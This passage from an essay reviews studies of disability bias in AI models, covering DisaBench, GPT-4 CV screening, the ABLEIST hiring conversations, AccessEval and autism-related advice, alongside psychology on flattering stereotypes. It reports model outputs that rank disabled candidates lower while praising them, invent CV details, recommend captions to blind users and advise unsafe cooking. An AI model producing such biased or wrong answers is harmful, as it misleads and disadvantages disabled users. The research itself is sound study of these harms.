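| Mental health | deepening a harmful spiral | 12 |
| Denial of human rights | restricting access to rights or services | 11 |
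| Digital strain | overloading users who process information differently | 12 |

Of the 175 prompts, 81 were ordinary requests and 94 were provocative. One ordinary prompt is a question about how a blind person can cook an egg, and a harmful answer is advice to touch the hot pan.

Two of the four annotators judged each of the 525 answers as harmful or safe, without knowing which model had written it. The annotators had experience of mobility, neurodiversity, mental health and low vision, but not deafness. They agreed on 382 answers and judged 17.5% of those harmful. A fifth rater judged 57 of the other 143 harmful, which brought the overall rate to 23.6%. This rater was an expert in provoking failures in AI systems but had no lived experience of disability, and flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators with relevant experience, so the overall rate may be slightly too low.

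Of the three models, Llama 4 Maverick gave harmful answers most often (32.0%), followed by Grok-3 (22.9%) and Microsoft's own model, Phi-4 (16.0%). Answers about vision were harmful more often (37.3%) than answers about hearing and speech (30.0%) or about neurodiversity and learning (17.5%). These figures don't show how often a typical user would get a harmful answer, because the team wrote more than half of the prompts to provoke one. The ordinary prompts are closer to everyday use, and 30.3% of the answers to those that could lead to lost opportunities were harmful.

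Two automatic filters missed nearly all the harm that the annotators found in the same answers. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 1% of the answers they considered harmful, and a hate-speech classifier flagged 2%. Both flagged only answers in the stereotyping category, so they missed every case of pity or glorification.

The annotators' agreement on whether an answer was harmful averaged 0.31, where 0 is chance. It was only 0.09 for pity and glorification, the lowest of the twelve categories, and 0.18 for erasure. Kim and colleagues think this is because disabled people really do disagree about these harms. They point out that the same guidelines produced better agreement on physical harm and stereotyping. Each annotator also gave the highest severity ratings to kinds of harm close to their own experience.

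The explanation is plausible, but the figure of 0.09 is based on only 33 answers, from eleven prompts and three models, so a few judgments could change it a lot. Suppose, for simplicity, that the same two people judge all 33. One flags four answers and the other flags five, with only one in common. They agree on 26 of the 33 answers, yet their score is just 0.10, because two people who rarely flag anything would agree on most answers by chance. If they had two flagged answers in common instead of one, the score would rise to 0.36, above the study's average.

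Something like this may have happened. The annotators disagreed most about identity advice and denial of human rights, where they disputed 33% of the answers. They presumably disputed no more than a third of the pity answers, even though that category had the lowest score. The category also combines pity with glorification, so some of the disputes may have been about pity alone.

DisaBench therefore gives modest support to the claim that disabled people disagree about when praise becomes harmful. Other evidence also supports this, such as the young people who regard resilience as a positive attitude while many activists are tired of hearing about it. The focus groups may have seemed more united partly because their members discussed the stories together, whereas the annotators rated the answers independently. A developer who asks one disabled colleague whether a text is patronising will get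 an informed opinion, but another disabled colleague may disagree.

### Pity in polite conversations and in pictures

Park and colleagues' simulation of autism shows how text that is considerate throughout can still express pity. Each of the four simulated students took a turn as the autistic one, for 120 runs in total. The profile of one student, Ayesha, described her as "curious, determined, independent". When the researchers added "autistic" to the list, the model still had the others make a point of being patient and accommodating with her.

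The simulated nonautistic students said in 77% of their answers that they had treated the autistic student differently because of autism. The autistic students hardly seemed to notice. They rated the difference in treatment at 2.18 out of 10 and the way the others treated them at 9.21 out of 10. Some answers praised the group for treating the autistic student "as an equal member", although anyone in a group project should be able to expect that.

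Part of this result is due to the questions, because the researchers asked outright whether autism had made a difference. The contrast was smaller when the question didn't mention autism. The nonautistic students then reported difficulties in 58% of conversations with an autistic partner and in 43% of conversations with each other.

Image generators portray disabled people less cheerfully than language models do. Earlier studies found that they tended to depict disabled people as sad wheelchair users. Tian and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion XL and DALL·E 3, with 100 pictures for each prompt. In both models, pictures of "a person with a disability" looked more like pictures of people with mobility impairments than like those of blind or deaf people.

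The mood of the pictures depended on the disability. People with physical or sensory disabilities often smiled in bright surroundings, while people with depression, bipolar disorder or anxiety tended to sit alone in dim rooms. Three raters, not selected for experience of disability, compared pictures from the two groups and chose the picture of mental illness as more negative in 46 of 48 judgements for Stable Diffusion and 41 of 48 for DALL·E. Some sadness is reasonable in a picture of depression, but GPT-4o-mini's personas with depression were almost always upbeat, so a user could get a gloomy picture and a cheerful post about the same imagined person.

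An automatic sentiment tool rated Stable Diffusion's pictures of mental illness as more negative than DALL·E's, but the raters chose DALL·E's as more negative in 66 of 93 judgements. Tian and colleagues think the tool relied too much on facial expressions and missed the posture and the dark backgrounds.

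## Praise and doubt together: hiring and advice

When a model ranks job applicants or advises a user, it may praise a disabled person and still make a decision that goes against them. Its praise for a blind teacher in a story involves no such decision.

### Two versions of one CV

In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to rank two versions of the same CV for a job. The CV belonged to one of the researchers, a disabled graduate student in computer science. The job was a real student research post at a large American software company, and the student had already passed the recruiter's first screening for it.

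The longer version had four extra items: a finalist spot for a leadership award, a $2,000 scholarship, an appearance on a student panel and membership of a national student association. Each item named a disability. The deaf version, for example, listed a national association of deaf students. The shorter version left these items out, as some of the researchers had been advised to do in real applications.

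The longer CV contained everything in the shorter one and more, so a fair ranking would put it first or, at worst, tied. GPT-4 put it first in only 15 of 60 trials. The researchers repeated the test with a customised GPT-4 with standing instructions to avoid ableism and value diversity. The table shows how often each version put the longer CV first, out of ten trials per disability.

| Disability named in the longer CV | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with instructions |
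|---|---|---|
| "Disability" | 5 | 10 |
| Blindness | 5 | 8 |
| Depression | 2 | 2 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 | 5 |
| Deafness | 1 | 9 |
| Autism | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 15 of 60 | 37 of 60 |

GPT-4 also made mistakes, preferring one of two identical CVs in three of ten trials. But random mistakes would not put the autism version last every time. In another check, extra awards unrelated to disability did not lower a CV's rank, so GPT-4 was not simply penalising anything off-topic.

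GPT-4's written comments were often complimentary. It used "commendable" 30 times, always about a CV that named a disability and usually next to a criticism. In one list of drawbacks, it described work on mental health advocacy as commendable but perhaps not relevant to a technical job. Its comments on these longer CVs used "research" 493 times, compared with 664 for the shorter ones, and "experience" 376 times, compared with 539, although both versions listed the same research and jobs. It described one candidate's research as centred on "AI for cerebral palsy", which was not in the CV. It found less leadership in the autism version, although that version listed an additional leadership award.

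GPT-4 praised the candidate's advocacy and played down their work. These comments show how it justified a ranking, but they may not reveal what caused the ranking, because a model's explanation of its own choice can be wrong.

The instructions helped most with deafness and with "disability" in general, the only two improvements that were statistically significant. They did not improve the results for depression. The study used one CV, one job and a model that OpenAI has since replaced, so its figures are not a guide to current software. Its design is still valuable because it compares the compliments with an actual choice.

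Some disabled applicants describe a similar experience with employers' systems. For *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026), Imteyaz interviewed 17 job seekers, who felt that AI hiring systems misrepresented them professionally and dehumanised them. They put effort into working around these systems, using their own AI tools to get past automated screening and teaching one another how to do it. Interviews like these can't establish why a system rejected anyone.

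### Two imagined managers discuss a candidate

In a larger study, *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) looked for praise and doubt in what models write about job candidates. They told six models to act as a recruitment tool and present their thinking as a conversation between two hiring managers. Each candidate was 35 and had five years' experience as a school teacher or software developer. Most were blind or autistic or had cerebral palsy, and many profiles also gave a gender, a nationality or a caste. The castes were Brahmin, historically a high-status group in India, and Dalit, a group long confined to stigmatised work.

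Each of the six models wrote five conversations per profile for each of the two jobs. With 47 profiles, that made 2,820 conversations. The researchers checked every conversation for eight kinds of harm. The percentages below are averages across the models.

| Measure | What counts | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| One-size-fits-all ableism | assuming that everyone with a disability has the same traits or needs | 90% |
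| Infantilisation | doubting the candidate's competence or independence because of the disability | 71% |
| Technoableism | presenting technology as a way to fix or overcome the disability | 92% |
| Anticipated ableism | worrying that parents, clients or others will object | 82% |
| Ability saviourism | offering help that the candidate hasn't asked for | 90% |
| Inspiration porn | admiring the candidate for an identity rather than for qualifications | 46% |
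| Superhumanisation | crediting the candidate with extraordinary skill or resilience because of an identity | 66% |
| Tokenism | valuing the candidate mainly for advancing diversity | 65% |

In text generated by Gemini 2.5, a manager superhumanised an autistic developer: "We could be looking at someone who writes bug-free code." Text generated by Llama 3.1 expressed doubt about a would-be teacher: "she's blind, how will she manage a classroom and interact with students?"

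Four people with experience of disability helped to refine the definitions. Three of the researchers then labelled conversations in batches of 20, discussing their disagreements after each batch. Their agreement, on a scale like DisaBench's, rose from 0.37 to 0.71. In the last batch it was 0.92 for inspiration porn but only 0.48 for technoableism. The team labelled 165 conversations by hand and had GPT-5 label the other 2,655. They tested GPT-5 on 60 hand-labelled conversations that they had not used to choose the model or its settings. It scored between 0.78 and 0.88, depending on the measure, where 1 means identifying every harmful and harmless case correctly.

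By these labels, 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates contained at least one of the eight harms, compared with 43.3% of those about a baseline candidate. Four standard filters, including Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation tool, flagged none of the conversations. The filters in DisaBench did little better.

Phutane and colleagues therefore trained a small version of Llama to detect the eight harms and released it. It rarely misses a case but raises many false alarms. On the same 60 conversations, it caught 97% of those with ability saviourism, but only 56% of the conversations it flagged for that harm contained it. A developer could use it to choose texts for a person to read, but not to count harms.

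### What the 58-fold increase means

Phutane and colleagues report that naming a disability increased the eight measures by between 1.15 and 58 times. Their detailed table lists rises of 147% to 5,833%, so the lower figure should apparently be about 1.5. The upper figure has a bigger problem, because most of the measures hardly apply to the baseline candidate.

The comparison with the baseline profile can't show whether models praise disabled candidates more extravagantly than others, only that they connect the praise with disability once a profile mentions one. Tokenism means valuing someone for advancing diversity, but the baseline profile listed the disability as "none" and gave no gender, caste or nationality, so the managers had no minority status to value. Praise counted as superhumanisation only if it was because of a marginalised identity, so a manager who called the baseline candidate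 a genius would not have counted.

The 58-fold figure for tokenism can't be an ordinary ratio. There were 60 baseline conversations, so the smallest possible share above zero is one in 60. A 58-fold increase from there would put tokenism in about 99% of the conversations about candidates with only a disability listed. But the same table shows tokenism rising by a further 51% when the candidate was also Dalit and either a woman or transgender, which is impossible from a starting point of 99%. Probably none of the baseline conversations contained tokenism, and the researchers replaced zero with a small number so they could divide by it. If so, the 58-fold figure depends on the number they chose.

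The baseline of 43.3% would probably have been lower without the line "Disability: none". Models often generated remarks that a candidate with no disability would save the company the cost of adjustments, and these remarks counted as harms. In making them, the managers in the conversations treated the lack of a disability as a qualification.

The 99.7% figure is also less alarming than it sounds, because a conversation counted as harmful even if one manager expressed a prejudice and the other refuted it. Some of the measures included reasonable remarks. GPT-4.1's comment that people with the right tools "can be just as productive as anyone else" counted as technoableism, though many blind programmers would say the same about screen readers. Offering a candidate assistive technology counted as saviourism, though employers in many countries are legally required to make such adjustments. The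 profiles also contained little besides age, experience and identity, so the managers had few other subjects to discuss.

This is much less of a problem when comparing disabled candidates with each other, because all their profiles name a disability. Models produced more superhumanisation for autistic candidates than for blind candidates or those with cerebral palsy, and more technoableism for blind candidates. They also produced more inspiration porn about aspiring teachers than about developers, often because a manager imagined what pupils would learn from having a disabled teacher.

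Tokenism was more common for disabled Dalits than for disabled Brahmins, and for disabled transgender candidates than for disabled men. Adding a marginalised gender or caste raised the measures of inspiration porn, superhumanisation and tokenism by 10% to 51% on average, while adding "man" or "Brahmin" raised them by only 6%. The researchers conclude that the harms compound one another. But the figures may only mean that a second minority status gives the managers a second characteristic to call diverse. The 47 profiles included a Dalit candidate with no disability, whose results would help to distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report them separately.

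### Does the praise make up for the doubt?

The six models mixed praise and doubt in different proportions.

| Model | Infantilisation | Superhumanisation | Tokenism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 76% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 73% | 84% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 77% | 60% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81% | 66% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 51% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88% | 70% | 82% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's responses were the least likely to question candidates' competence and the most likely to credit them with extraordinary gifts. Llama 3.1 showed nearly the opposite pattern. Claude would therefore rank well ahead in a test for open doubt alone, but last in a test for extravagant praise alone. Infantilisation and superhumanisation were both so common in DeepSeek-V3's conversations that they must have occurred together in well over half of them.

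Part of that overlap comes from the format. The prompt asked for "an elaborate back-and-forth discussion", which is easy to write by giving one manager the doubts and the other the replies. But the format doesn't determine the content of the replies. A manager who hears doubts about a blind teacher could point to her five years of teaching, which the profile mentions. According to Phutane and colleagues, the models often wrote about diversity, resilience or government incentives instead. In one of GPT-4.1's conversations, a manager calls a transgender Dalit candidate with cerebral palsy significant for the school's diversity, then warns that parents might resist.

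The study did not measure hiring. The prompt asked each model to end with the candidate's probability of success, which could have shown whether praise or doubt prevailed, but the paper reports no results for it. Glazko and colleagues did measure a choice, and the model they tested ranked disabled candidates lower despite complimenting them. They tested only one model, though, so their result does not show that the six models here would also have turned the disabled candidates down. Phutane and colleagues cite a later study of AI interviews, *Surveilling Suitability* (Kameswaran and colleagues, 2026), as further evidence of disability bias in hiring systems.

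### Answers to practical questions

Disabled people also ask models for help, and the quality of those answers matters more than their tone. In *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) asked 21 models 234 general questions on subjects such as education, health care and money. They then asked a version of each question for each of nine kinds of disability, 2,106 in all. For example, one general question was how parents can support their children's education at home, and one disability version was about children with vision impairments.

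Another model graded the answers for relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity. Between 23% and 57% of the disability answers scored at least 5% lower than the general ones, depending on which model answered. The share was 49% for GPT-4o and 29% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

These percentages are hard to interpret because they count only the pairs in which the disability answer was worse. Even if disability made no difference, random variation would give the disability answer a lower score in up to half of the pairs. For sentiment, which Panda and colleagues measured with VADER, the figures were between 50% and 62%, little more than chance would produce. A lower score may also reflect a harder question, since advising the parents of a blind child takes specialist knowledge that general advice to parents doesn't.

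The errors are better evidence. Models recommended captions and sign language interpreters to people with visual impairments, and a screen reader, which turns text into speech, to people with hearing impairments. One described a nonexistent credit card programme for people with mental health conditions. A friendly but wrong answer is worse than a blunt one that admits ignorance, because the user may act on the error.

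### Social advice after a user mentions autism

Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, tested whether models give different social advice to users who say they are autistic. They wrote a dilemma for each of 12 common stereotypes about autistic people. For introversion, a tired user asks whether to join colleagues for drinks or politely decline. Six models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, turned each dilemma into 120 variations. The same models then had to choose one of the two options, with and without a line such as "I am autistic". Including some further checks, the study collected 345,000 answers.

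When users mentioned autism, the models were on average about 2.4 times as likely to advise declining an invitation. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate rose nearly fivefold, from 15.5% to 74.4%, while the other five models' rates roughly doubled. Most models were also more likely to recommend staying at home instead of going on a date, choosing a familiar film over a new one, and letting a rude stranger go rather than confronting them. Mentioning autism made little difference in the dilemmas about honesty, meanness or low intelligence.

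To see whether stereotypes explained the changes, the researchers also had users describe themselves directly, for instance as introverted. If "autistic" worked as a synonym for "introverted", both descriptions should have changed the advice in the same dilemmas, but the dilemmas matched only loosely. General caution towards anyone who seems vulnerable may explain some of the remaining changes.

Some change in the advice is reasonable, since people who mention autism presumably want it taken into account. A noisy bar after a long day can be exhausting for an autistic person, and the user in the example already sounds reluctant. The test also forced a choice, whereas an answer in an ordinary chat could suggest going for half an hour or ask what the user finds difficult about such evenings. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers wrote the disclosures rather than collecting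 them from real users. The results show a strong tendency under these conditions, but they don't measure how many people have stayed at home because of such advice.

Wohn and colleagues also interviewed 11 autistic adults, who disagreed about whether the cautious advice was good. One was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking someone out, while another thought the same answer made sense. One was glad not to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". Another said of the advice, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." The study's title comes from a participant's reaction to an answer that seemed to treat the user as an emotionless alien. Most participants still said they would tell a model about their autism if they wanted this kind of advice.

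When several participants saw a chart during the interview of how far the advice shifted, they assumed the reasons were condescending. They judged the advice more kindly after reading a model's explanation, which focused on the autistic person's comfort. An ordinary user sees only the considerate explanation, because the shift is visible only when someone compares many answers.

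## Does flattery exclude? The argument premise by premise

Bombieri and colleagues conclude that the models' posts reinforce "exclusionary narratives", a phrase that can mean two things. A portrayal may leave out parts of a person's life, as when a chatbot's deaf persona never mentions a job. Or it may lead others to exclude the person, as when a manager who has read many such posts doesn't consider a deaf colleague for promotion.

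Researchers can detect topic omission, which is leaving things out of a text, by comparing texts. But counting words can't show that a text caused people to exclude someone from a job or a party. Omission and exclusion can each happen without the other. A staff newsletter might profile a blind engineer without mentioning her engineering, and her career might be unharmed because her managers know her work. A fuller profile that covers her bridges, her hiking and her children could still prompt a nervous manager to leave her off a site visit, just because it mentions that she is blind.

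The claim that flattering portrayals cause people to be left out needs an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Models portray disabled people favourably but within a few themes.
2. Readers form expectations of disabled people from such portrayals.
3. Those expectations affect whom people hire, invite and accommodate.
4. Praise makes the pattern hard to notice and shifts attention from barriers to attitude.

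Bombieri and colleagues make versions of several of these claims, though they don't set the argument out in steps. They warn, for example, that holding disabled people up as resilient may normalise the conditions that forced them to be resilient. They present this as a risk and couldn't test it, because their study involved no readers.

If claims 1 to 3 are true, exclusion follows. Claim 4 explains why nobody stops it. The conclusion is less certain than any single claim because it depends on all of the first three. If each of those had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be about 51%.

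### Do models keep to a few themes?

The evidence that the portrayals are favourable is good, at least for the models in *Shiny Stories*, but "few themes" is harder to establish. Bombieri and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort each list of distinctive words into at most ten themes. All four lists had exactly ten, including those for generic personas and real Reddit users, so the number of themes can't show that the disabled personas' posts were narrower than anyone else's. The claim therefore depends on which themes appeared and on the recurring story of challenge, growth and acceptance, which the study didn't count.

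A better measure would be how similar the posts are to one another. If 50 posts by blind personas all covered accessibility, pride and community, a reader would learn only about those three topics, however many of the posts they read. Posts by generic personas might be just as repetitive, each with a hike, a café and a sunset, but few readers would conclude that people in general do nothing else.

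### Do readers form expectations from what they read?

Someone who has never worked with a blind person must get their expectations from other sources, and psychologists have shown that even a short flattering text can change what people believe about a group. Kay, Day and colleagues (2013), in *The insidious (and ironic) effects of positive stereotypes*, gave students one of three fake newspaper articles. One reported that scientists had found Black people to be better athletes than white people, even in childhood. Another similarly claimed that Black people were less intelligent, and the third was about the seabed.

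The students then took what looked like an unrelated survey, rating how much they thought nature explained any differences between Black and white people, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (mostly). Those who had read about athletes averaged 6.04, compared with 4.88 for those who read the article on intelligence and 5.05 for those who read the one on the seabed. Repeating the experiment produced similar results.

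In another experiment, 107 American adults rated how likely various men were to cheat or be involved in a crime. They rated men with stereotypically Black names as more likely to do so after reading a complimentary article about Black athletes (an average of 5.27 out of 9) than after reading one that described Black people as more violent (4.49) or the seabed article (4.43).

If praise for disabled people works the same way, repeated posts about resilient blind women could strengthen the belief that blind people are a different sort of person and bring less flattering beliefs to mind. But Kay and colleagues tested only one stereotype, and the articles they used stated it outright and cited Harvard researchers and the journals *Science* and *Nature* in support. They acknowledge that this scientific setting may itself have suggested a biological difference. A chatbot's post in the voice of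 one blind woman contains no claim about anyone else. Kay and colleagues' samples were also small, and several of the differences barely reached statistical significance.

Readers may also draw conclusions from what a flattering text omits, which Kervyn, Bergsieker and Fiske (2012) call the innuendo effect. When they described women in a work setting as warm and friendly, people judged the women less competent than men with the same description. This is the closest link between topic omission and a low opinion of someone's abilities. A reader who learns that a deaf man is proud, kind and active in his community, but learns nothing about his work, may assume that there isn't much to say about it. Readers seem to need an existing stereotype to infer what was left out, though, since the same description lowered judgments of the men's competence less.

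### What happened when an AI coach gave biased advice

Taheri, El Alaoui and colleagues (2026) came closer to language models in *I followed what felt right, not what I was told*, where they tested whether a short conversation with an AI changes how well people recognise ableism. In their experiment, 160 American adults read 20 short scenes involving a disabled character. Half contained a subtle slight, such as a colleague talking to the character as if to a child, and half were neutral. Participants rated on seven-point scales whether the character would call the encounter a standard social experience, and how the character would feel about it.

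Five days later, the participants returned for one of four activities, with 40 people in each group. Three groups chatted with a disabled character played by GPT-4o. In one of these, a coach that only the participant could see made subtly ableist suggestions, such as sharing the character's excitement about a new project but hinting that it might be too hard for her. In another, the coach made inclusive suggestions, such as asking what excited her most about the project. The third group had no coach. The fourth group read a seven-page training text about such slights instead of chatting. Everyone then rated 20 new scenes.

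The table shows how the average ratings changed. A fall for the ableist scenes means that people saw more wrong with them.

| Activity | Ableist scenes: standard experience | Ableist scenes: character's feelings | Neutral scenes: standard experience | Neutral scenes: character's feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with biased coach | −0.75 | −0.74 | +0.11 | −0.07 |
| Chat with inclusive coach | −0.21 | −0.28 | +0.24 | +0.20 |
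| Chat without a coach | −0.18 | −0.24 | +0.10 | +0.15 |
| Reading | −0.29 | −0.58 | −0.26 | −0.20 |

The biased coach made people better at recognising ableism. On the question about standard experiences, the gap between their ratings of neutral and ableist scenes grew by 0.85 points, compared with 0.45 for the inclusive coach, 0.28 for no coach and 0.03 for reading. Only the difference between the biased coach and reading was statistically significant. Taheri and colleagues think people learned by resisting the biased coach's suggestions. One participant found the coach's topics "rude and offensive" and ignored them.

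Noticing slights more readily had a drawback. Across all the scenes, ratings of the characters' feelings fell by 0.41 points after the biased coach but only 0.04 after the inclusive one. People who had just read the training text also became more suspicious of ordinary encounters.

The results support the claim that a model's words can change how people think about disability, since half an hour was enough to do it. But the participants noticed the bias and pushed back, which counts against the simpler idea that readers absorb whatever bias a model's text contains. Some even objected to excessive praise, and one complained that the coach "wanted to keep giving compliments" when the character was asking about a job.

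Taheri and colleagues measured judgements of written scenes immediately after the activity, so the experiment can't show how anyone would treat a disabled colleague a month later. They also excluded 63 of the 223 people who came back for the second session, because their data were incomplete or invalid. If people dropped out of some activities more than others, the groups may have differed in ways that affected the results.

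### Warm, incompetent and overlooked

The stereotype content model is a well-known psychological explanation of how people can be kind to a group and still exclude it. Fiske, Cuddy, Glick and Xu proposed it in *A model of (often mixed) stereotype content* (2002). In this model, people judge groups mainly by warmth (whether they seem friendly and trustworthy) and competence (whether they seem capable). People tend to see high-status groups as competent and groups they compete with as cold. They rate many groups high on one measure and low on the other.

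The view of disabled people as warm but not very competent has appeared in surveys in 15 countries, including the United States, Germany and India. Older people are viewed similarly, and Cuddy, Norton and Fiske (2005) describe the prejudice against them as a mixture of negative and seemingly positive beliefs, which distinguishes it from open hostility.

The BIAS map extends the model from beliefs to behaviour. (BIAS stands for "behaviors from intergroup affect and stereotypes".) Cuddy, Fiske and Glick, in *The BIAS Map*, distinguish active behaviour, which takes deliberate effort, from passive behaviour, which is more a matter of whom people associate with and whom they neglect. Perceived warmth makes active help more likely and harassment less likely. Perceived competence makes people more willing to associate with a group and less likely to neglect it. Together, these rules give four combinations:

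| How people see the group | Typical emotion | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and competent | admiration | help and association |
| Warm but not competent | pity | help and neglect |
| Competent but not warm | envy | association and harassment |
| Neither | contempt | harassment and neglect |

Suppose an office hires a man with cerebral palsy. Everyone holds doors for him and offers to carry his coffee, but nobody asks for his opinion on the budget or invites him to the pub. His colleagues remember all the help they gave, so they would be surprised to hear that they were excluding him.

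This is benevolent ableism, meaning ableism expressed as kindness, protection or praise. *Hostile, Benevolent, and Ambivalent Ableism* (Nario-Redmond, Kemerling and Silverman, 2019) collected disabled people's accounts of prejudice, including strangers who insisted on giving unwanted help and people who talked to them as if they were children.

Research on other groups suggests that flattering beliefs can influence decisions. Czopp (2010) asked white participants to act as careers advisers to a pupil who was struggling academically but excelled at sport. The files differed only in the photograph, which showed either a Black or a white pupil. Men who strongly believed in positive stereotypes of Black people advised the Black pupil to put sport ahead of schoolwork and gave the white pupil the opposite advice. General dislike of Black people didn't predict the difference. The women in the study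 didn't show this pattern.

King and colleagues (2012) found that protective beliefs about women made men less likely to give women the challenging work that helps a career. A manager might spare a disabled employee a difficult client for the same reason. GPT-4 complimented the disabled applicants it ranked lower, but that doesn't show that human readers would do the same.

### Are the models' personas really "incompetent"?

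The BIAS map predicts neglect only for groups that people see as lacking competence, and it isn't clear that the models' posts, which describe disabled people as determined advocates, give that impression. Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, divide competence into ability and assertiveness, and a determined advocate is surely assertive. A reader who took the posts at face value might see disabled people as both warm and competent, and the BIAS map predicts that people help and associate with groups they see that way.

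Nicolas and Caliskan's results give this objection some support. They asked three models from 2024 or earlier to list 50 characteristics for each of 87 social groups. On a scale from −1 (low ability) to +1 (high ability), the characteristics averaged 0.55 for ChatGPT and 0.67 for Mixtral, one of the models in *Shiny Stories*. People's descriptions in an earlier study averaged about 0.25. The two chatbots also described groups as more sociable and moral than people did. A model's flattery can therefore include ability as well as niceness, but these averages cover many kinds of groups, including occupations, so they don't measure how the models describe disabled people in particular.

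One possible reply is that a reader can believe someone is very good at living with a disability and still doubt their accounting skills. The models' posts contain plenty of evidence of courage but relatively little about jobs, so they leave existing doubts about disabled workers unchanged. The posts would then be a missed opportunity to reduce those doubts, but they would cause exclusion only if readers took the lack of information about work as a bad sign, as the innuendo effect suggests they might.

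Praise for resilience could also make people less willing to provide accommodations, even if it doesn't make anyone seem incompetent. A lecturer who has read that blind students overcome every obstacle may think a student who asks for accessible slides isn't trying hard enough. Admiration could then lead the lecturer to refuse her the slides, which is a different kind of exclusion from keeping her off a difficult project out of pity. This effect of admiration is plausible, but the BIAS map doesn't predict it, and the experiments on race and gender didn't test it.

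The evidence about behaviour has limits too. Cuddy and colleagues based the BIAS map on two surveys with 616 people and two experiments with 350, and they studied tendencies to behave in certain ways towards groups, not actual hiring decisions. Treatment also depends on the situation. *Ableism differs by disability, gender and social context* (2023) reports experiments in which 2,000 adults judged short scenes about issues such as employment and relationships, and their prejudice varied with the disability, the person's gender and the setting. Someone who would happily hire a deaf woman might still be uneasy about dating her, so a single general expectation can't explain every decision.

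### Why people rarely object to praise

Kay and colleagues also tested whether people notice complimentary bias by asking students whether the article they had just read contained any biased information. Of those who had read about Black athletes, 44.4% reported bias, compared with 73.9% of those who had read that Black people were less intelligent. In a separate experiment, readers of the article on intelligence reported more negative feelings (an average of 3.18 on a scale from 1 to 9) than readers of the article on athletes (2.04), who were about as calm as readers of the article on the seabed (2.14).

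The difference in noticing bias is fragile. With 50 usable answers, the percentages correspond to 12 of 27 students and 17 of 23. If one more student had reported bias in the article on athletes, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Other research makes the finding more believable. Mae and Carlston (2005) found that people judged a speaker who made positive remarks about a group to be less prejudiced than one who made negative remarks.

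*The Influence of Accessibility on Perceptions of People with Disabilities* applies a similar idea to disability. It describes inspiration porn as a double-edged prejudice that shows disabled people's strengths but values them for rising above their disability. People may consciously endorse this kind of prejudice without recognising it as a problem.

People are more likely to notice a flattering stereotype when it describes them. In an experiment by Czopp (2008), Black and white participants watched a friendly conversation in which a white man praised Black people as athletes. Black participants liked him less and thought him more prejudiced than white participants did. When he left the compliment out, the two groups liked him equally. Disabled people in Gadiraju and colleagues' focus groups also readily recognised inspiration porn in a chatbot's stories. So flattering stereotypes may be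 hard to notice mainly for people they don't describe, who often include the developers, moderators and employers with the power to change things.

### From barriers to attitude

Praise might also make an unfair situation seem acceptable. Kay and Jost (2003) found that people who read about someone who was poor but happy saw society as fairer. Becker and Wright (2011) exposed women to flattering stereotypes of women, and the women became less interested in collective action for change, partly because the existing system seemed fairer to them. Openly hostile stereotypes increased women's interest in collective action.

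"Disabled but resilient" has the same structure as "poor but happy". If a man in a wheelchair seems to thrive without a lift, a reader may see less need for the lift. SPSSI (2020), a society of psychologists who study social issues, credits policy with some of the most enduring improvements, including access to buildings, integration at school and work, and laws against discrimination. If a portrayal led readers to admire disabled people's attitudes instead of supporting such policies, it would divert them from measures that have worked.

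The models' posts only partly fit this account, because they do call for inclusion, though in general terms. "Lawyer", "government" and "denied" were all more typical of the real Reddit posts, and someone reading "Let's build a more inclusive world" wouldn't know whom to contact. The experiments on fairness used texts about poverty and women, so we don't know whether such a post makes readers more or less willing to support a new lift.

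### The case for positive portrayals

Article 8 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities commits states to promoting "positive perceptions" of disabled people. A developer who trained a chatbot to write about blind people with respect and optimism could reasonably say the chatbot was doing what the convention recommends.

In *Inspired by the Paralympics* (2018), Bartsch, Oliver and colleagues found experimental evidence that Paralympic coverage could reduce stigma by arousing viewers' empathy. This seriously challenges the view that inspiring portrayals must do harm. Such coverage may be condescending, as activists argue, but it may still make viewers less prejudiced.

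Critics also need to say what should replace the cheerful posts. If a chatbot wrote as bluntly about pain, debt and unemployment as the disabled Reddit users in *Shiny Stories* do, a reader who already doubts that disabled people can work might take this as confirmation. In the stereotype content model, pity also goes with low perceived competence. Honest accounts of hardship could therefore lead to more neglect than flattering ones.

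Positive stereotypes also sometimes benefit the people they describe. Levy (1996) found that older people did better on memory tests after subtle reminders of the association between age and wisdom. Blatant ones tend to backfire. In Siy and Cheryan (2013), a white partner gave Asian American participants a maths task and told some of them that all Asians are good at maths. Those participants were angrier and felt that the partner saw them only as members of their race. Bombieri and colleagues accept that disabled people will also differ in their reactions. One person may like being portrayed as a model of resilience, while another may find it disrespectful to the pain they endure.

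These are good reasons to reject the idea that praise always excludes, but they don't justify every kind of praise. Unlike a Paralympic race, a chatbot's post about a blind woman's inner strength often shows no particular achievement, so it may not have the benefits of watching the race. Article 8 doesn't settle the matter either, because it also commits states to combating stereotypes and to promoting recognition of disabled people's skills and their contributions at work. A post full of pride that never mentions a job does little to promote that recognition.

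### An experiment that would test the argument

The studies of race and gender support parts of the argument by analogy, and the coaching experiment shows that a model can influence judgements about disability. But none of these studies had people read a model's portrayals of disabled people and then measured how those readers treated a disabled person.

Such an experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly assign people to read one of four sets of ten posts:

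- posts that a model wrote as blind people
- the same posts with a job and a hobby added to each
- posts by real blind people
- posts about something else, such as gardening

Afterwards, in what seemed to be a separate task, participants would choose whom to interview from two equally qualified applicants, one of whom mentioned being blind. They could also decide whether to spend part of a budget on screen-reading software and whom to invite on a team outing.

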